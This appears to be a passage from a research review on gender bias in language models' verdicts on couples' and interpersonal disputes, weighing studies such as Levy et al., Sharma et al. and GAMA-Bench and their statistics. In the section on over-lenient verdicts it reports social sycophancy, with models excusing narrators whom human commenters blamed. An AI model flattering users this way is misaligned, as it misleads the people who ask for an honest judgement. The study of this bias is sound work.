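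All thirteen models favored women's names over neutral names, and neutral names over men's. GPT-4o, for example, chose a woman over a neutrally named spouse 58% of the time, and a neutrally named spouse over a man 55% of the time. The neutral names' middle position is hard to interpret because most of the models classified most of these names as male when they had to pick a gender.

### How much depends on the disputes

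The differences between men and women were statistically significant in every model, but the 5,220 prompts are just 29 quarrels repeated with different names, so a few quarrels can determine a model's score. Meta's Llama 2 13B, for example, showed no gap on childcare, sex, friends or the general household, and more than two thirds of its overall score came from the five disputes about money.

Disputes in which one side is plainly wrong also affect the score. In one, a spouse comes home drunk and wants sex, and the other does not. A model that always supports the spouse who refuses will do so whichever name that spouse has, so the dispute adds nothing to the bias score. GPT-4o chose the woman 52% of the time in the six disputes about sex and 77% in the three about friends. Its overall figure of 60% averages disputes where the names hardly mattered with disputes where they mattered a great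 deal.

Not every model consistently sided with the spouse who refused sex. In all the disputes about sex, the first spouse wants sex, or more of it, and the second does not. Google's Flan-T5-XXL scored 1.05 on these disputes. S(M,W) cannot exceed 1, so S(W,M) must have been −0.05 or lower, which means that the model sided with the wife more than half the time when she wanted sex and her husband didn't.

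To check their results, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 write 80 more disputes and gave them to nine models. All nine still chose the woman more often than the man, but the margins changed considerably. The table shows how often six of these models chose the woman.

| Model | 29 original disputes | 80 disputes written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 53% |
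| Llama 2 13B | 56% | 51% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 77% |

Llama 2 7B had one of the larger gaps on the original disputes and almost none on the new ones. The direction of the bias is much better established than its size, and a ranking of models by bias score could change with a different set of disputes.

A later rerun supports this reading. For *GenderBench*, a collection of gender-bias tests, Pikuliak (2025) ran the combined 109 disputes on twelve mostly newer models in the spring of 2025. The models again favoured women, choosing them between 56% and 82% of the time. GPT-4o chose the woman 77% of the time, whereas Levy and colleagues' figures for the same disputes average 66%. According to the documentation for the test, called *RelationshipLevy*, the rerun used a different list of names and asked who was "more likely to be right". These changes, which a user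 would consider trivial, may have caused the difference of eleven percentage points, although OpenAI could also have updated the model in the meantime.

### What a forced choice does to a slight preference

Levy and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so a model that leans only slightly towards Emma chooses her on every repetition, just as a model that strongly prefers her does. The 82% for text-davinci-002 is therefore the share of prompts on which the model chose the woman, and it doesn't measure how close those decisions were.

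Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, measured how much counting only a model's top answer can exaggerate a preference. The study tested models built to make automated decisions. In one task, they guessed whether a girl or a boy had written a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but when it named one of the two, it chose "girl" 89% of the time. When "can't tell" was also an option, four of the six models chose it for every such phrase. Guessing who wrote a phrase is different from judging a marriage, but the same exaggeration can occur in any test that counts only the top answer.

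The bias score can also miss an effect of swapping the names. If a model picks one spouse with high confidence, the swap may lower that confidence without changing the choice.

### The wife's name and the wife's position

Sixteen of the disputes are traditional, meaning that one spouse has more authority or expects the other to look after the home. The other thirteen are egalitarian, meaning that the spouses decide as equals or that gender roles play no part. In every traditional dispute, the first-named spouse has the husband's traditional role. Any name can fill either role, so the design separates a spouse's role from the gender of the name. For example, when Emma wants to watch television and Henry wants help with the dishes, Emma has the husband's traditional role.

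Most models sided with the second-named spouse more often in traditional disputes than in egalitarian ones, and the rest did so about equally often in both. This held whether that spouse had a woman's, a man's or a neutral name. The models thus tended to favour the traditionally female position as well as women's names. Levy and colleagues had expected the models to reproduce traditional stereotypes. They suggest that models treat relationships as a female domain.

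A simpler explanation is that many people would support the second spouse in some of these disputes without considering anyone's gender. In five of the sixteen traditional disputes, the first spouse wants sex, or more of it, and the second doesn't. In another, the first insists that the second stay at home with the children, while the second wants the option to work. The finding is good evidence that the models did not defend male authority, but weaker evidence that they favour the wife's role as such.

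The egalitarian disputes are meant to be a baseline, but they cover different topics from the traditional ones. All the disputes about money and friends are egalitarian, and all those about childcare and chores are traditional, so a difference between the two groups could come from the topic. Researchers can't fix this by swapping the roles while keeping the conduct the same, because here the conduct defines the role.

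Levy and colleagues report that in most models the preference for women's names is weaker in traditional disputes than in egalitarian ones, but the published scores are inconsistent. For text-davinci-002, they give 0.675 for traditional disputes, 1.246 for egalitarian ones and 1.269 for all disputes together, but an average cannot be higher than both of its parts. The scores by topic do average out to the overall scores for this model and for GPT-4o, so they are a safer basis for conclusions.

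The childcare scores are especially useful for testing the rival predictions about mothers. In three of the four disputes, one parent wants to exercise or see friends and the other wants help with the children. If models penalised mothers for failing to be caring, as the backlash account predicts, they would more often side against the parent who goes out when that parent is the mother, and the bias score would be negative. The score was positive in twelve models and zero in Llama 2 13B.

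GPT-4o judged the spouse who wanted help, or the option to work, to be right 29 percentage points more often when that spouse was the wife. This is evidence against backlash, at least in these older models. But swapping the spouses' genders changes both parents at once, so the models may have been harder on absent fathers, more sympathetic to overburdened mothers, or both.

### Parallel stories about men and women

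The second early test asked models to judge one person instead of choosing between two. In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) asked ten models whether the main character of a short story had acted morally. The models could answer "moral", "immoral", "both" or "can't say", and in the main experiment they also explained their answer. The test used 908 pairs of stories, each pair with a man as the main character in one story and a woman in the other. About 250 pairs concerned family or romantic relationships.

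In one pair of scenarios, Andrew looks up a video to study for a test and gets distracted by other videos. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled this immoral because he should have been concentrating. When Lily did the same, it labelled her behaviour moral and added that breaks can help people learn. A more favourable view of women, or a tendency to treat them as less responsible, could explain the difference. A norm of protecting women from harm cannot, because nobody else is involved.

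The paper's abstract reports that GPT models showed "bias in 68-85% of cases". These percentages cover only the pairs in which the two verdicts differed, and they give the share of those pairs in which the woman received the better verdict. For the three GPT models, verdicts differed in 18% to 24% of all pairs. Across all ten models, they differed in 6% to 24% of pairs, and the woman did better in 63% to 88% of those.

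GPT-3.5-turbo gave different verdicts on 218 pairs, of which 149 favoured the woman and 69 the man. That is a net shift towards the woman of 80 stories in 908, or 9 percentage points. The newer GPT-4-turbo was more consistent, differing on only 161 pairs, but it was also more one-sided, with 137 favouring the woman and 24 the man, a net shift of 12 points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the smallest net shift, at 3 points.

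These rates don't show how often gender changes a verdict in everyday use, because the scenarios were not a random sample. Bajaj and colleagues started with about 166,000 scenarios and used an older GPT-3.5 model to select those where its answer depended on the character's gender or was uncertain. This selection raises the number of verdicts that differ by gender, probably most for other GPT models. Its effect on which gender benefits is less obvious, since a story could pass the filter whichever way the verdict changed.

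Changing a name can alter a verdict even when the gender stays the same. When Bajaj and colleagues replaced the main character's name with another of the same gender, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict on 14% of 100 stories about men and 12% of 100 about women. They take this as a sign that their results are robust. But GPT-3.5-turbo's rate when the gender changed was 24%, only about twice as high, so many of the differing verdicts may have little to do with gender. The lopsided split in those verdicts is better evidence that the model favors one gender.

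Some differences come from misreadings. In one pair, Thomas waits for his boyfriend to reply before texting again, and Tanya does the same with her girlfriend. Claude 3 Opus praised Thomas's patience but condemned Tanya for calling and texting repeatedly, which she had not done.

In seven of the ten models, verdicts differed more often in stories about romantic relationships than in those about family or work. For Llama 3 70B, the rate was 21% in romantic stories and 11% in family ones. This might mean that gender matters most between partners, but Bajaj and colleagues often changed both partners' genders in romantic stories. When they had changed only one, the models tended to base their explanations on the couple's apparent homosexuality. Changing both genders can't show whose gender changed the verdict, and Levy and colleagues' comparison of husbands and wives has the same limitation.

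## Whose gender matters: 11,270 Reddit disputes in four versions

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in all four combinations of narrator and counter-party gender, then asked four models to judge every version. This design separates the effect of the narrator's gender from that of the counter-party's. The counter-party's gender mattered considerably more. The models were slightly more lenient towards female narrators, and much harsher towards narrators of either gender when the counter-party was a woman.

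### Posts, models and verdicts

Sharma and colleagues required 70% agreement among commenters and kept only posts with exactly one counter-party and a stated gender for both people. The counter-party is a romantic partner in about 36% of the posts, a relative in 30% and a friend in 17%.

GPT-5 mini is a small model from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 70B is a 2024 model from Meta, and Qwen3-32B is from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("DeepSeek" below), is a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model. Each model had to choose between YTA and NTA and give a one-sentence reason.

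In the real post that resembles the quarrel about the master's degree, all four models excused the narrator when both partners were men. Qwen wrote that the boyfriend himself had decided to enrol and not continue. When the boyfriend became a girlfriend, three of the four models flipped and blamed the narrator. Qwen called the narrator's refusal inconsiderate, and Llama faulted him for putting his finances before her goals. Neither mentioned that she had chosen to enrol and drop out.

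GPT-5 mini also switched to YTA, but it blamed both partners, him for pressuring her over her career and her for quitting childishly. The two-answer scheme doesn't distinguish shared blame from full blame, so some flips are milder than the labels suggest.

### From flips to a net shift

Each post allows four comparisons that change one person's gender. A flip favours women if the model blames the narrator only when the narrator is a man, or only when the counter-party is a woman.

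GPT-5 mini gave usable verdicts for 45,065 comparisons, and its verdict flipped in 4,828 of them (10.7%). Of these flips, 3,502 (73%) favoured women and 1,326 favoured men. The net shift in women's favour is (3,502 − 1,326) / 45,065, or 4.8 percentage points. Across the four models, 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts flipped, 64% to 73% of flips favoured women, and the net shift was 1.7 to 5.2 points.

These totals combine two effects of very different sizes. Each odds ratio in the next table shows how the odds of blaming the narrator change when the person in the second column is rewritten as a woman.

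| Model | Whose gender changes | Verdicts that flip | Flips favouring women | Net shift towards women | Odds ratio for blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | counter-party | 12.0% | 84% | 8.1 points | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | narrator | 9.4% | 58% | 1.6 points | 0.65 |
| Llama | counter-party | 6.0% | 82% | 3.8 points | 8.1 |
| Llama | narrator | 4.4% | 62% | 1.0 points | 0.48 |
| Qwen | counter-party | 20.5% | 73% | 9.4 points | 2.7 |
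| Qwen | narrator | 17.6% | 53% | 1.1 points | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | counter-party | 6.5% | 70% | 2.6 points | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | narrator | 6.2% | 57% | 0.9 points | 0.74 |

The shares of narrators blamed in each version are easier to relate to actual quarrels.

| Model | Two men (MM) | Woman narrates, man is counter-party (FM) | Man narrates, woman is counter-party (MF) | Two women (FF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
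| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 13% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama | 7% | 6% | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen | 20% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 3% | 2% | 6% | 5% |

The two middle columns, which matter most for husbands and wives, show that GPT-5 mini blamed men for their conduct towards women in 23% of disputes and women for the same conduct towards men in 13%. But in the outer columns, a woman who describes a conflict with her sister or girlfriend is more likely to be blamed than a man who describes the same conflict with his brother or boyfriend.

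Flip rates also include noise. Sharma and colleagues collected five verdicts on each version of 150 posts and checked how often a verdict matched the majority of its five. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched 90% to 93% of the time on average, which implies that two answers to the identical text would differ roughly 10% to 20% of the time. Repetition alone could therefore produce its flip rate of 10.7%, as well as DeepSeek's flip rate. Llama, and probably Qwen, flipped more often than noise alone would explain. For Llama, the most consistent model, noise would explain a flip rate of at most 4%.

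The direction of the flips is much stronger evidence, since chance can't explain a split of 3,502 to 1,326. The net shift measures the asymmetry better than the flip rate does, because random flips largely cancel out of it. Random flips also pull the 73% towards 50%, so it probably understates how one-sided the effect of gender is.

The 4,828 flips are also not independent of one another. The four comparisons form a loop from MM to MF to FF to FM and back to MM, so a post whose verdict changes at all must flip at least twice. GPT-5 mini's flips came from only 2,300 posts, about a fifth of the total. The imbalance remains when counting posts instead of flips. When the counter-party became a woman, GPT-5 mini moved from excusing to blaming the narrator in at least one comparison in 1,838 posts, and from blaming to excusing in 430.

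### Why ninefold odds change so few verdicts

The odds ratios come from a regression that uses the equation for b1, b2 and b3 with a separate baseline for each post. A female narrator lowers the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model, and a female counter-party multiplies them by 2.7 to 9.2.

For GPT-5 mini, the figure of 9.2 seems to contradict the rise from 14% to 23% between MM and MF, which is an odds ratio of only about 1.8. But the smaller ratio compares all disputes pooled together, while the larger one compares each dispute with itself. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, explain that the two differ whenever the outcome is yes or no and the groups, which here are posts, have different baselines. They give an approximation for converting one coefficient into the other:

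b(pooled) ≈ b(within post) / √(1 + 0.346·σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the posts' baselines on the log-odds scale. The more the posts differ in how blameworthy the narrator seems, the more the pooled coefficient shrinks.

An invented set of 100 disputes shows why. In each row of the table, a female counter-party multiplies the odds of blame by 9.2.

| Kind of dispute | Number | Narrator blamed, male counter-party | Narrator blamed, female counter-party |
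|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator clearly in the right | 75 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Close call | 15 | 25% | 75% |
| Narrator clearly in the wrong | 10 | 99% | 99.9% |
| All disputes | 100 | 14% | 22% |

Nearly all the additional blame comes from the 15 close calls. In the other 85 disputes, the odds of blame also rise ninefold, but the verdict almost never changes. Overall, blame rises from 14% to 22%, an odds ratio of about 1.8.

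The regression for GPT-5 mini has an even more extreme baseline. In a dispute between two men with an average baseline, the fitted probability of blame is about 6 in 100,000, and it rises to about 54 in 100,000 when the counter-party is a woman. No user would notice that change, so the ninefold ratio matters only in disputes where the model could plausibly give either verdict.

The odds ratios are also a poor guide to which model is most biased in practice. Qwen has the smallest odds ratio for the counter-party (2.7) but the largest net shift (9.4 points), because more of its verdicts are close calls. Llama's odds ratio is three times as high, yet its net shift is less than half as large. By either measure, the counter-party's gender matters more than the narrator's, with a net shift three to nine times as large.

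The interaction, b3, was not significant in any model, so the narrator's gender had about the same effect on the odds whether the counter-party was a man or a woman. Dyadic morality predicts this if the effects of intent and vulnerability multiply. The result counts against the idea that a man breaks a special rule by hurting a woman, since the models were also harsher on women who hurt women. Llama's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction, but GPT-5 mini's and Qwen's are close to zero.

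### Whether the narrator's gender really matters less

Part of the difference between narrator and counter-party may come from English, whose first-person pronouns have no gender. A narrator's gender can therefore depend on a single tag. In the post about used contact lenses, changing the narrator from a man to a woman means changing "28m" to "28f". Changing the boyfriend to a girlfriend alters more than a dozen words, because "he", "him" and "his" recur.

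If a model gives little weight to a single tag, its verdicts would barely change with the narrator's gender, even if it treated men and women very differently. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, the text also expressed the intended gender less reliably for narrators (92%) than for counter-parties (100%). The true gap between the two effects could therefore be smaller than the measured one. Adding more cues to the narrator's gender, such as "as her husband" or "as his wife", would help test this.

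There are also substantive reasons to expect a gap. Narrators explain their own motives at length, but readers see the counter-party only through the narrator's description. If readers use gender to fill in what a story leaves out, as Graso and Reynolds suggest, they have more to fill in about the counter-party. Backlash against women who assert their interests may also partly offset the leniency towards female narrators, a possibility Sharma and colleagues mention.

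Research on people offers some support for a real gap. Bolzoni and Capraro point out that in moral dilemmas, people protect women more than men when the victim's gender varies, but Capraro and Sippel (2017) found no significant difference when the decision-maker's gender varied. Betti and colleagues also found little effect of the narrator's gender in matched forum posts, but their results don't show whether commenters share the models' larger asymmetry.

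### How the models rate the counter-party

Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the counter-party on seven qualities, from 1 to 10, in all four versions of about 1,690 posts (15% of the total). The table shows the average change in each rating when the counter-party changes from a man to a woman. The last two columns cover GPT-5 mini with a male narrator, and separate disputes in which the verdict changed to blaming the narrator from those in which he remained not at fault.

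| Rating of the counter-party | Average change, range across models | GPT-5 mini, verdict flips to blame | GPT-5 mini, narrator still excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | +0.30 to +0.61 | +0.43 | +0.30 |
| Need for protection | +0.31 to +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.30 |
| Harm suffered | +0.29 to +0.47 | +0.49 | +0.27 |
| Sympathy | +0.42 to +0.50 | +0.69 | +0.41 |
| Reasonableness | +0.29 to +0.49 | +0.82 | +0.41 |
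| Agency (control over the situation) | −0.22 to −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Responsibility for the conflict | −0.55 to −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.35 |

The last column shows that the counter-party's gender affects how GPT-5 mini rates a dispute even when the verdict stays the same. Someone who asks for advice instead of a verdict might notice this in the tone of the answer. But the changes are small. When a model rated the same version repeatedly, its ratings typically varied by 0.38 to 1.25 points, so the effect of gender is visible only in averages over many posts.

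Typecasting by gender predicts the direction of these changes. A woman who suffers more and bears less responsibility fits the trade-off that Gray and Wegner described, and Reynolds and colleagues found that people more readily see women as victims. But if typecasting produced the flips, changes in vulnerability and agency should predict them especially well, and they don't. The most consistent predictors were changes in harm, sympathy and reasonableness, each significant in three of the four models in both comparisons. Where the association was significant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the change in reasonableness raised the odds of a flip by 34% to 62%. Changes in agency predicted flips in both comparisons only for GPT-5 mini.

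The agency question was an imperfect test of typecasting because it was about how much control the counter-party had over how the situation unfolded, whereas Gray and Wegner define agency as the capacity to do right or wrong. A woman could have little control over her partner's decision and still be fully capable of treating him badly. The responsibility question is closer to their concept, and answers to it predicted flips in both comparisons for GPT-5 mini and Qwen. But it also overlaps with the verdict. A model that blames a man for refusing to move will naturally hold his girlfriend less responsible and call her behaviour more reasonable, whatever led it to blame him.

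Sharma and colleagues present their results as a women-are-wonderful effect. The higher ratings for reasonableness fit that account, which predicts a kinder view of what a woman does, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it explains the results better than typecasting does. The models rated only the counter-party, so the ratings don't test typecasting's prediction that narrators seem more blameworthy when the other person seems more vulnerable. The models also didn't rate anyone's moral character, which the women-are-wonderful account is mainly about.

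Sharma and colleagues call the ratings exploratory and acknowledge that the ratings don't establish what caused the verdicts. An experiment could test this by stating outright how much the counter-party was hurt and what she or he intended. If the effect of gender then shrank, assumptions about harm and intent would be a likely source of it.

### Couples, relatives and friends

The effect of the counter-party's gender varies with the type of dispute. Llama labelled each post with whichever of 47 themes applied, and a second regression estimated how much each theme adds to the net shift with the other themes held constant. The figures below are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

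| Theme | Posts | GPT-5 mini | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1,022 | +7.3* | +2.7* | +7.7* | +0.9 |
| Housework | 336 | +5.1* | +1.8 | +7.2* | +0.1 |
| Communication | 4,821 | +4.4* | +1.1* | +2.9* | +1.5* |
| Relationships | 6,444 | +3.3* | +1.3* | +3.3* | +1.3* |
| Friends | 1,945 | −4.7* | −2.6* | −5.3* | −0.8 |
| Family | 4,717 | −4.6* | −2.5* | −5.3* | −1.9* |
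| Roommates | 345 | −4.5* | −3.4* | −4.7 | −2.4 |

GPT-5 mini's average shift for the counter-party is 8.1 points, so a theme that adds or removes five points has a substantial effect. Housework and roommates have opposite effects, although both involve people who share a home. This suggests that the asymmetry has more to do with being a couple than with living together. The theme labels are imperfect, since Llama and a human annotator often chose somewhat different sets, but such errors are more likely to make these differences look smaller than to create them.

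The pattern is similar when posts are grouped by the counter-party's relationship to the narrator. Based on approximate post counts calculated from the published percentages, when the counter-party became a woman, GPT-5 mini switched to blaming the narrator in about 27% of posts about a romantic partner and to excusing the narrator in about 3%. In posts about a relative, the figures were 9% and 4%. A small share of verdicts seems to flip in each direction whatever the relationship, but the strong lean towards women appears mainly in disputes between partners.

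The effect may be weaker in families because models infer from family roles who owes what to whom, and so rely less on gender. Age could also contribute, since many of the relatives are parents and some research on humans suggests that people protect young women in particular. The family category also combines mothers, sisters, daughters and in-laws, so its average could hide a strong effect for one of them and none for another. The weaker average therefore doesn't show that models treat mothers and fathers alike.

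For the narrator's gender, the only significant theme in any model was education, in GPT-5 mini. The results therefore show no sign of the pattern that backlash would predict, in which female narrators fare worse in particular kinds of quarrel. But testing for backlash would require labels for how the narrator behaved, because a theme such as housework covers both women who do all the chores and women who refuse to do any.

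### Without couples, and from other countries

To check whether same-sex couples explain the result, Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression on the 6,855 posts that clearly did not involve a romantic relationship. A female counter-party still multiplied the odds of blame in all four models, by about 2.1 (Qwen) to 4.2 (Llama). A female narrator still lowered the odds significantly in three models, while the effect in Qwen narrowly missed significance.

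So attitudes to such couples can't explain all of the effect. GPT-5 mini's ratio for the counter-party fell from 9.2 to no more than 4.2, which fits the weaker effect among relatives and friends. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because these ratios also depend on how much the posts in each set vary.

The second check tested whether the result depends on whose point of view the model takes. On 766 posts, Sharma and colleagues told the models to answer as a person, a man or a woman from one of 19 countries, including Norway, Nigeria and Pakistan. In three models, a female counter-party significantly increased blame of the narrator in all 57 combinations. DeepSeek blamed narrators too rarely for a separate analysis of each country. The models usually blamed female narrators less, but this effect was less often significant.

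Krys and colleagues (2018) found that the women-are-wonderful effect in people is smaller in countries with greater gender equality. The models' asymmetry showed no clear relationship with equality, which could mean that it differs from the human effect or that the models don't imitate people from these countries well enough to reproduce it. Sharma and colleagues caution that giving a model a nationality is a crude substitute for studying how people there reason. The check is better evidence that the asymmetry survives changes to the instructions than that it exists across cultures, partly because all the disputes came from an English-language, largely Western forum.

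### Small and older models

None of the four models was among the most capable when the paper appeared in October 2026, so the figures may not describe the chatbots most people use. But the results don't suggest that the problem fades with newer models, since GPT-5 mini's overall net shift is twice that of the older Llama.

Bolzoni and Capraro asked ten mostly newer models how acceptable it would be to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They varied the gender of the person harmed, much as the counter-party comparison does. Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. The gap was 6.00 points on the seven-point scale for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 but only 0.27 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The latter may be an underestimate, since Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of 50 times when the victim was a woman and never when the victim was a man.

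Results from a question about torture and catastrophe can't replace results from one about chores or rent. But they make it unlikely that the preference for protecting women was confined to older models, and risky to apply GPT-5 mini's figures to any other model without testing that model.

### Too harsh in one version or too lenient in the other

A swap test shows that two verdicts differ, but not which one is wrong. The difference could mean that models are too harsh on people who upset women or, equally, that they are too lenient on people who upset men. There is good evidence that models excuse narrators too readily in general, which fits the second explanation.

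Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models 2,000 forum posts in which the top commenter had blamed the narrator. The models excused the narrator in 42% of the posts on average, with a range of 18% to 65% across models. In one post, the narrator had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up, but the top commenter pointed out that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home.

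In Sharma and colleagues' set, the forum blamed the narrator in about 20% of posts. Llama and DeepSeek blamed the narrator much less often than that in every version. GPT-5 mini came close to the forum's rate when the counter-party was a woman (21% to 23%) but fell well below it when the counter-party was a man (13% to 14%). These three models look too lenient towards narrators in disputes with men. Qwen, by contrast, matched the forum's rate when the counter-party was a man and exceeded it by nine or ten points when the counter-party was a woman.

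Totals can be similar even when decisions on individual posts differ. In some posts, GPT-5 mini blamed the narrator only when the counter-party was changed to a woman. The forum had blamed the narrator in 32.5% of these posts, compared with 16.6% of posts where the model's verdict never flipped. For Llama, the figures were 44.3% and 17.4%. In the flipped posts where the forum had blamed the narrator, changing the counter-party to a woman brought the model into agreement with the forum.

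This concentration is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because posts that flipped in the opposite direction were also unusually likely to be ones where the forum had blamed the narrator (36.0% for GPT-5 mini and 31.9% for Llama). If a model tends to excuse people, its verdicts will be least certain for narrators who behaved badly, so those verdicts will change more easily in either direction. Only Llama's flips towards blame were clearly more concentrated in these posts than that general pattern would explain.

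In 1,838 posts, GPT-5 mini blamed the narrator only when the counter-party was a woman. The forum had also blamed the narrator in about 600 of these. If the forum's verdict is taken as correct, the model was too lenient on the narrator in those 600 when the counter-party was a man, and too harsh in the other 1,240 or so when the counter-party was a woman. By this rough measure, excessive leniency accounts for about a third of such posts in GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek, a quarter in Qwen and 44% in Llama.

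The forum is an imperfect standard because its commenters judged each post with the original genders and may themselves have been harder on people who upset women. If so, some of the verdicts that look too lenient were fair. The division still matters for correcting the asymmetry, because excusing more narrators when the counter-party is a woman would make Llama and DeepSeek treat men and women more equally but also move their overall rates of blame even further from the forum's.

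## When the narrator confesses: tone, empathy and full blame in open answers

*Harsher on Male?* tests models on cases where the narrator's fault is much less open to doubt than in many of the Reddit disputes. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator admits to bad behaviour, such as listening to a partner's private recordings or offering to drop a complaint if a coworker takes the whole weekend shift. The models answer in their own words instead of choosing a label, so the test covers tone as well as blame. All ten models in the main experiment were harsher on men who mistreated their girlfriends than on women who mistreated their boyfriends in the same way.

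### Keeping gender out of the stories

For each story, the researchers first specified a type of conflict, one of three levels of severity (mild friction, moderate control or extreme coercion) and one of three styles (vulnerable, entitled or aggressive). Several language models then wrote matching scenarios, using placeholders for the aggressor and the victim and avoiding objects that readers might associate with men or women.

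A different model then reviewed each scenario, and the researchers discarded any that hinted at someone's gender, seemed unrealistic, didn't match the intended severity or showed behaviour that wasn't clearly unreasonable. A model rewrote the remaining scenarios as first-person posts by the aggressor, and experts removed any that still read unnaturally or contained subtle cues. The researchers added gender only after these steps.

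The intimate track covers five kinds of conflict between partners: financial control, invasion of privacy, emotional blackmail, minor violence and interference with a partner's career or plans. Each post begins with "I am a woman" or "I am a man", and the partner is a boyfriend or girlfriend to match. In one pair, the narrator runs a small city apiary with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on a stand. The woman writes that "my boyfriend needs to trust my vision", and the man writes the same about his girlfriend. Every post ends by asking whether the narrator's reaction is reasonable and what the partner should do.

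The public track covers false accusations, misunderstandings in public places, bullying and stolen credit at work, competition for resources in an emergency, and other public disputes. Only the opening sentence changes in these posts. The other person remains "my coworker" or "the driver", and the post can end with an excuse or a complaint instead of a question.

The instruction to avoid gendered objects may explain some unusual settings, such as the beekeepers and a couple who train for bird-mimicry competitions. These settings reduce the risk of hidden gender cues, but they resemble the quarrels people take to a chatbot less than Reddit posts do.

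### Men and women who mistreat a partner

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each made two of the ten models, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI each made one. Each model answered both versions of every scenario once. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, one of the ten, then scored every answer on six measures. The table gives the averages across the ten models for the intimate track.

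| Measure | What the evaluator recorded | Male narrator | Female narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive wording | words or phrases condemning the narrator, such as "toxic" or "red flag" | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Therapeutic wording | words or phrases excusing or empathising with the narrator, such as "insecure" | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Severity | strength of the warning, from 1 (minimal issue) to 5 (extreme danger) | 3.09 | 2.69 |
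| Empathy | share of the answer that validates or rationalises the narrator's feelings | 11.7% | 20.7% |
| Instruction | share of the answer that corrects or lectures the narrator | 67.6% | 53.3% |
| Full blame | share of answers that hold the narrator fully responsible | 82.8% | 59.8% |

Men received 3.3 more punitive words per answer, a severity rating 0.40 higher and full blame 23 percentage points more often. The share of the answer that showed empathy was 9 percentage points lower for men. All of these differences were in the same direction in all ten models.

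For the full-blame figure, the evaluator had to classify each answer as holding the aggressor fully responsible, both people equally responsible or the victim mostly responsible. It had no category for answers that put most of the blame on the narrator and a little on the partner. A small change of emphasis can move an answer from one category to another, so a gap of 23 points doesn't mean that the models shifted a quarter of the blame.

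The gap also varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fully blamed men in 90.2% of answers and women in 67.9%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest gap, fully blaming men in 76.7% of answers and women in 39.3%. Moonshot AI's Kimi-2.5 had the smallest, with 95.7% for men and 88.2% for women.

Kimi's gap is small partly because it rarely assigns anyone less than full blame. Only 4.3% of male narrators and 11.8% of female narrators escaped full blame, so women were nearly three times as likely to escape it. The ratio is about 3.3 for GPT-5.4 and 2.6 for Doubao. The relative gap between men and women is therefore similar in all three models, although a user would notice the difference far more often with Doubao.

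The researchers tested whether the gaps could be due to chance with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs lean consistently in one direction. The gaps in punitive wording, therapeutic wording, empathy and instruction were significant for every model in both tracks. The published tests don't cover severity or full blame, but the intimate-track gaps on those measures are too large and consistent to be plausibly due to chance.

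GAMA-Bench states gender in the first sentence, which Levy and colleagues avoided doing, and the asymmetry still appears. Safety training may make models more careful when a prompt mentions gender, but it did not make them even-handed here.

### Minor violence, mild friction and the right amount of blame

Graso and Reynolds suggest that people use gender to guess how dangerous an unclear act is. If models do the same, gender should matter most when the conduct is physical. The results for minor violence support this prediction only in part. The gaps in severity and punitive wording were both largest for minor violence, with a severity gap of 0.49 points compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for the other kinds of conflict. But the full-blame gap was smallest for minor violence (19 points) and largest for invasion of privacy (26 points), where differences in strength are irrelevant.

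The gaps tended to narrow as the misconduct became more severe, though they did not disappear. This fits the idea that gender matters most when a story leaves room for interpretation. If a model fully blames nearly everyone for extreme coercion, the rates for men and women can't differ much, which could also explain the narrowing for full blame. It doesn't explain the narrowing in word counts, which have no upper limit.

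GAMA-Bench also helps show whether models are too harsh on one gender or too lenient on the other, which the Reddit disputes left open. The reviewers kept only scenarios in which the narrator clearly behaved unreasonably, and in the published examples from the intimate track the partner does nothing comparable. An answer that holds both people equally responsible therefore looks too lenient. On average, the models blamed the partner at least as much as the narrator in 40% of the answers to women and 17% of the answers to men. The bigger error in assigning blame therefore seems to be that models are too lenient towards women.

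Tone is different, because there is no standard for how much sympathy a person who admits to a wrong should get. The narrator who listened to the bird-mimicry recordings confesses to feeling insecure and shut out. A good friend might well address those feelings while making clear that listening was wrong. If that is the right response, the answers to men fall short, since they contained little more than half as much empathy as the answers to women.

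### Checking the evaluator

These figures depend on how a language model classified other models' answers, and its input identified the aggressor and the victim. It might have classified the same sentence as a condemnation when the narrator was a man and as a gentle correction when the narrator was a woman. Withholding the original post would not have hidden the narrator's likely gender, because the answers also refer to boyfriends and girlfriends.

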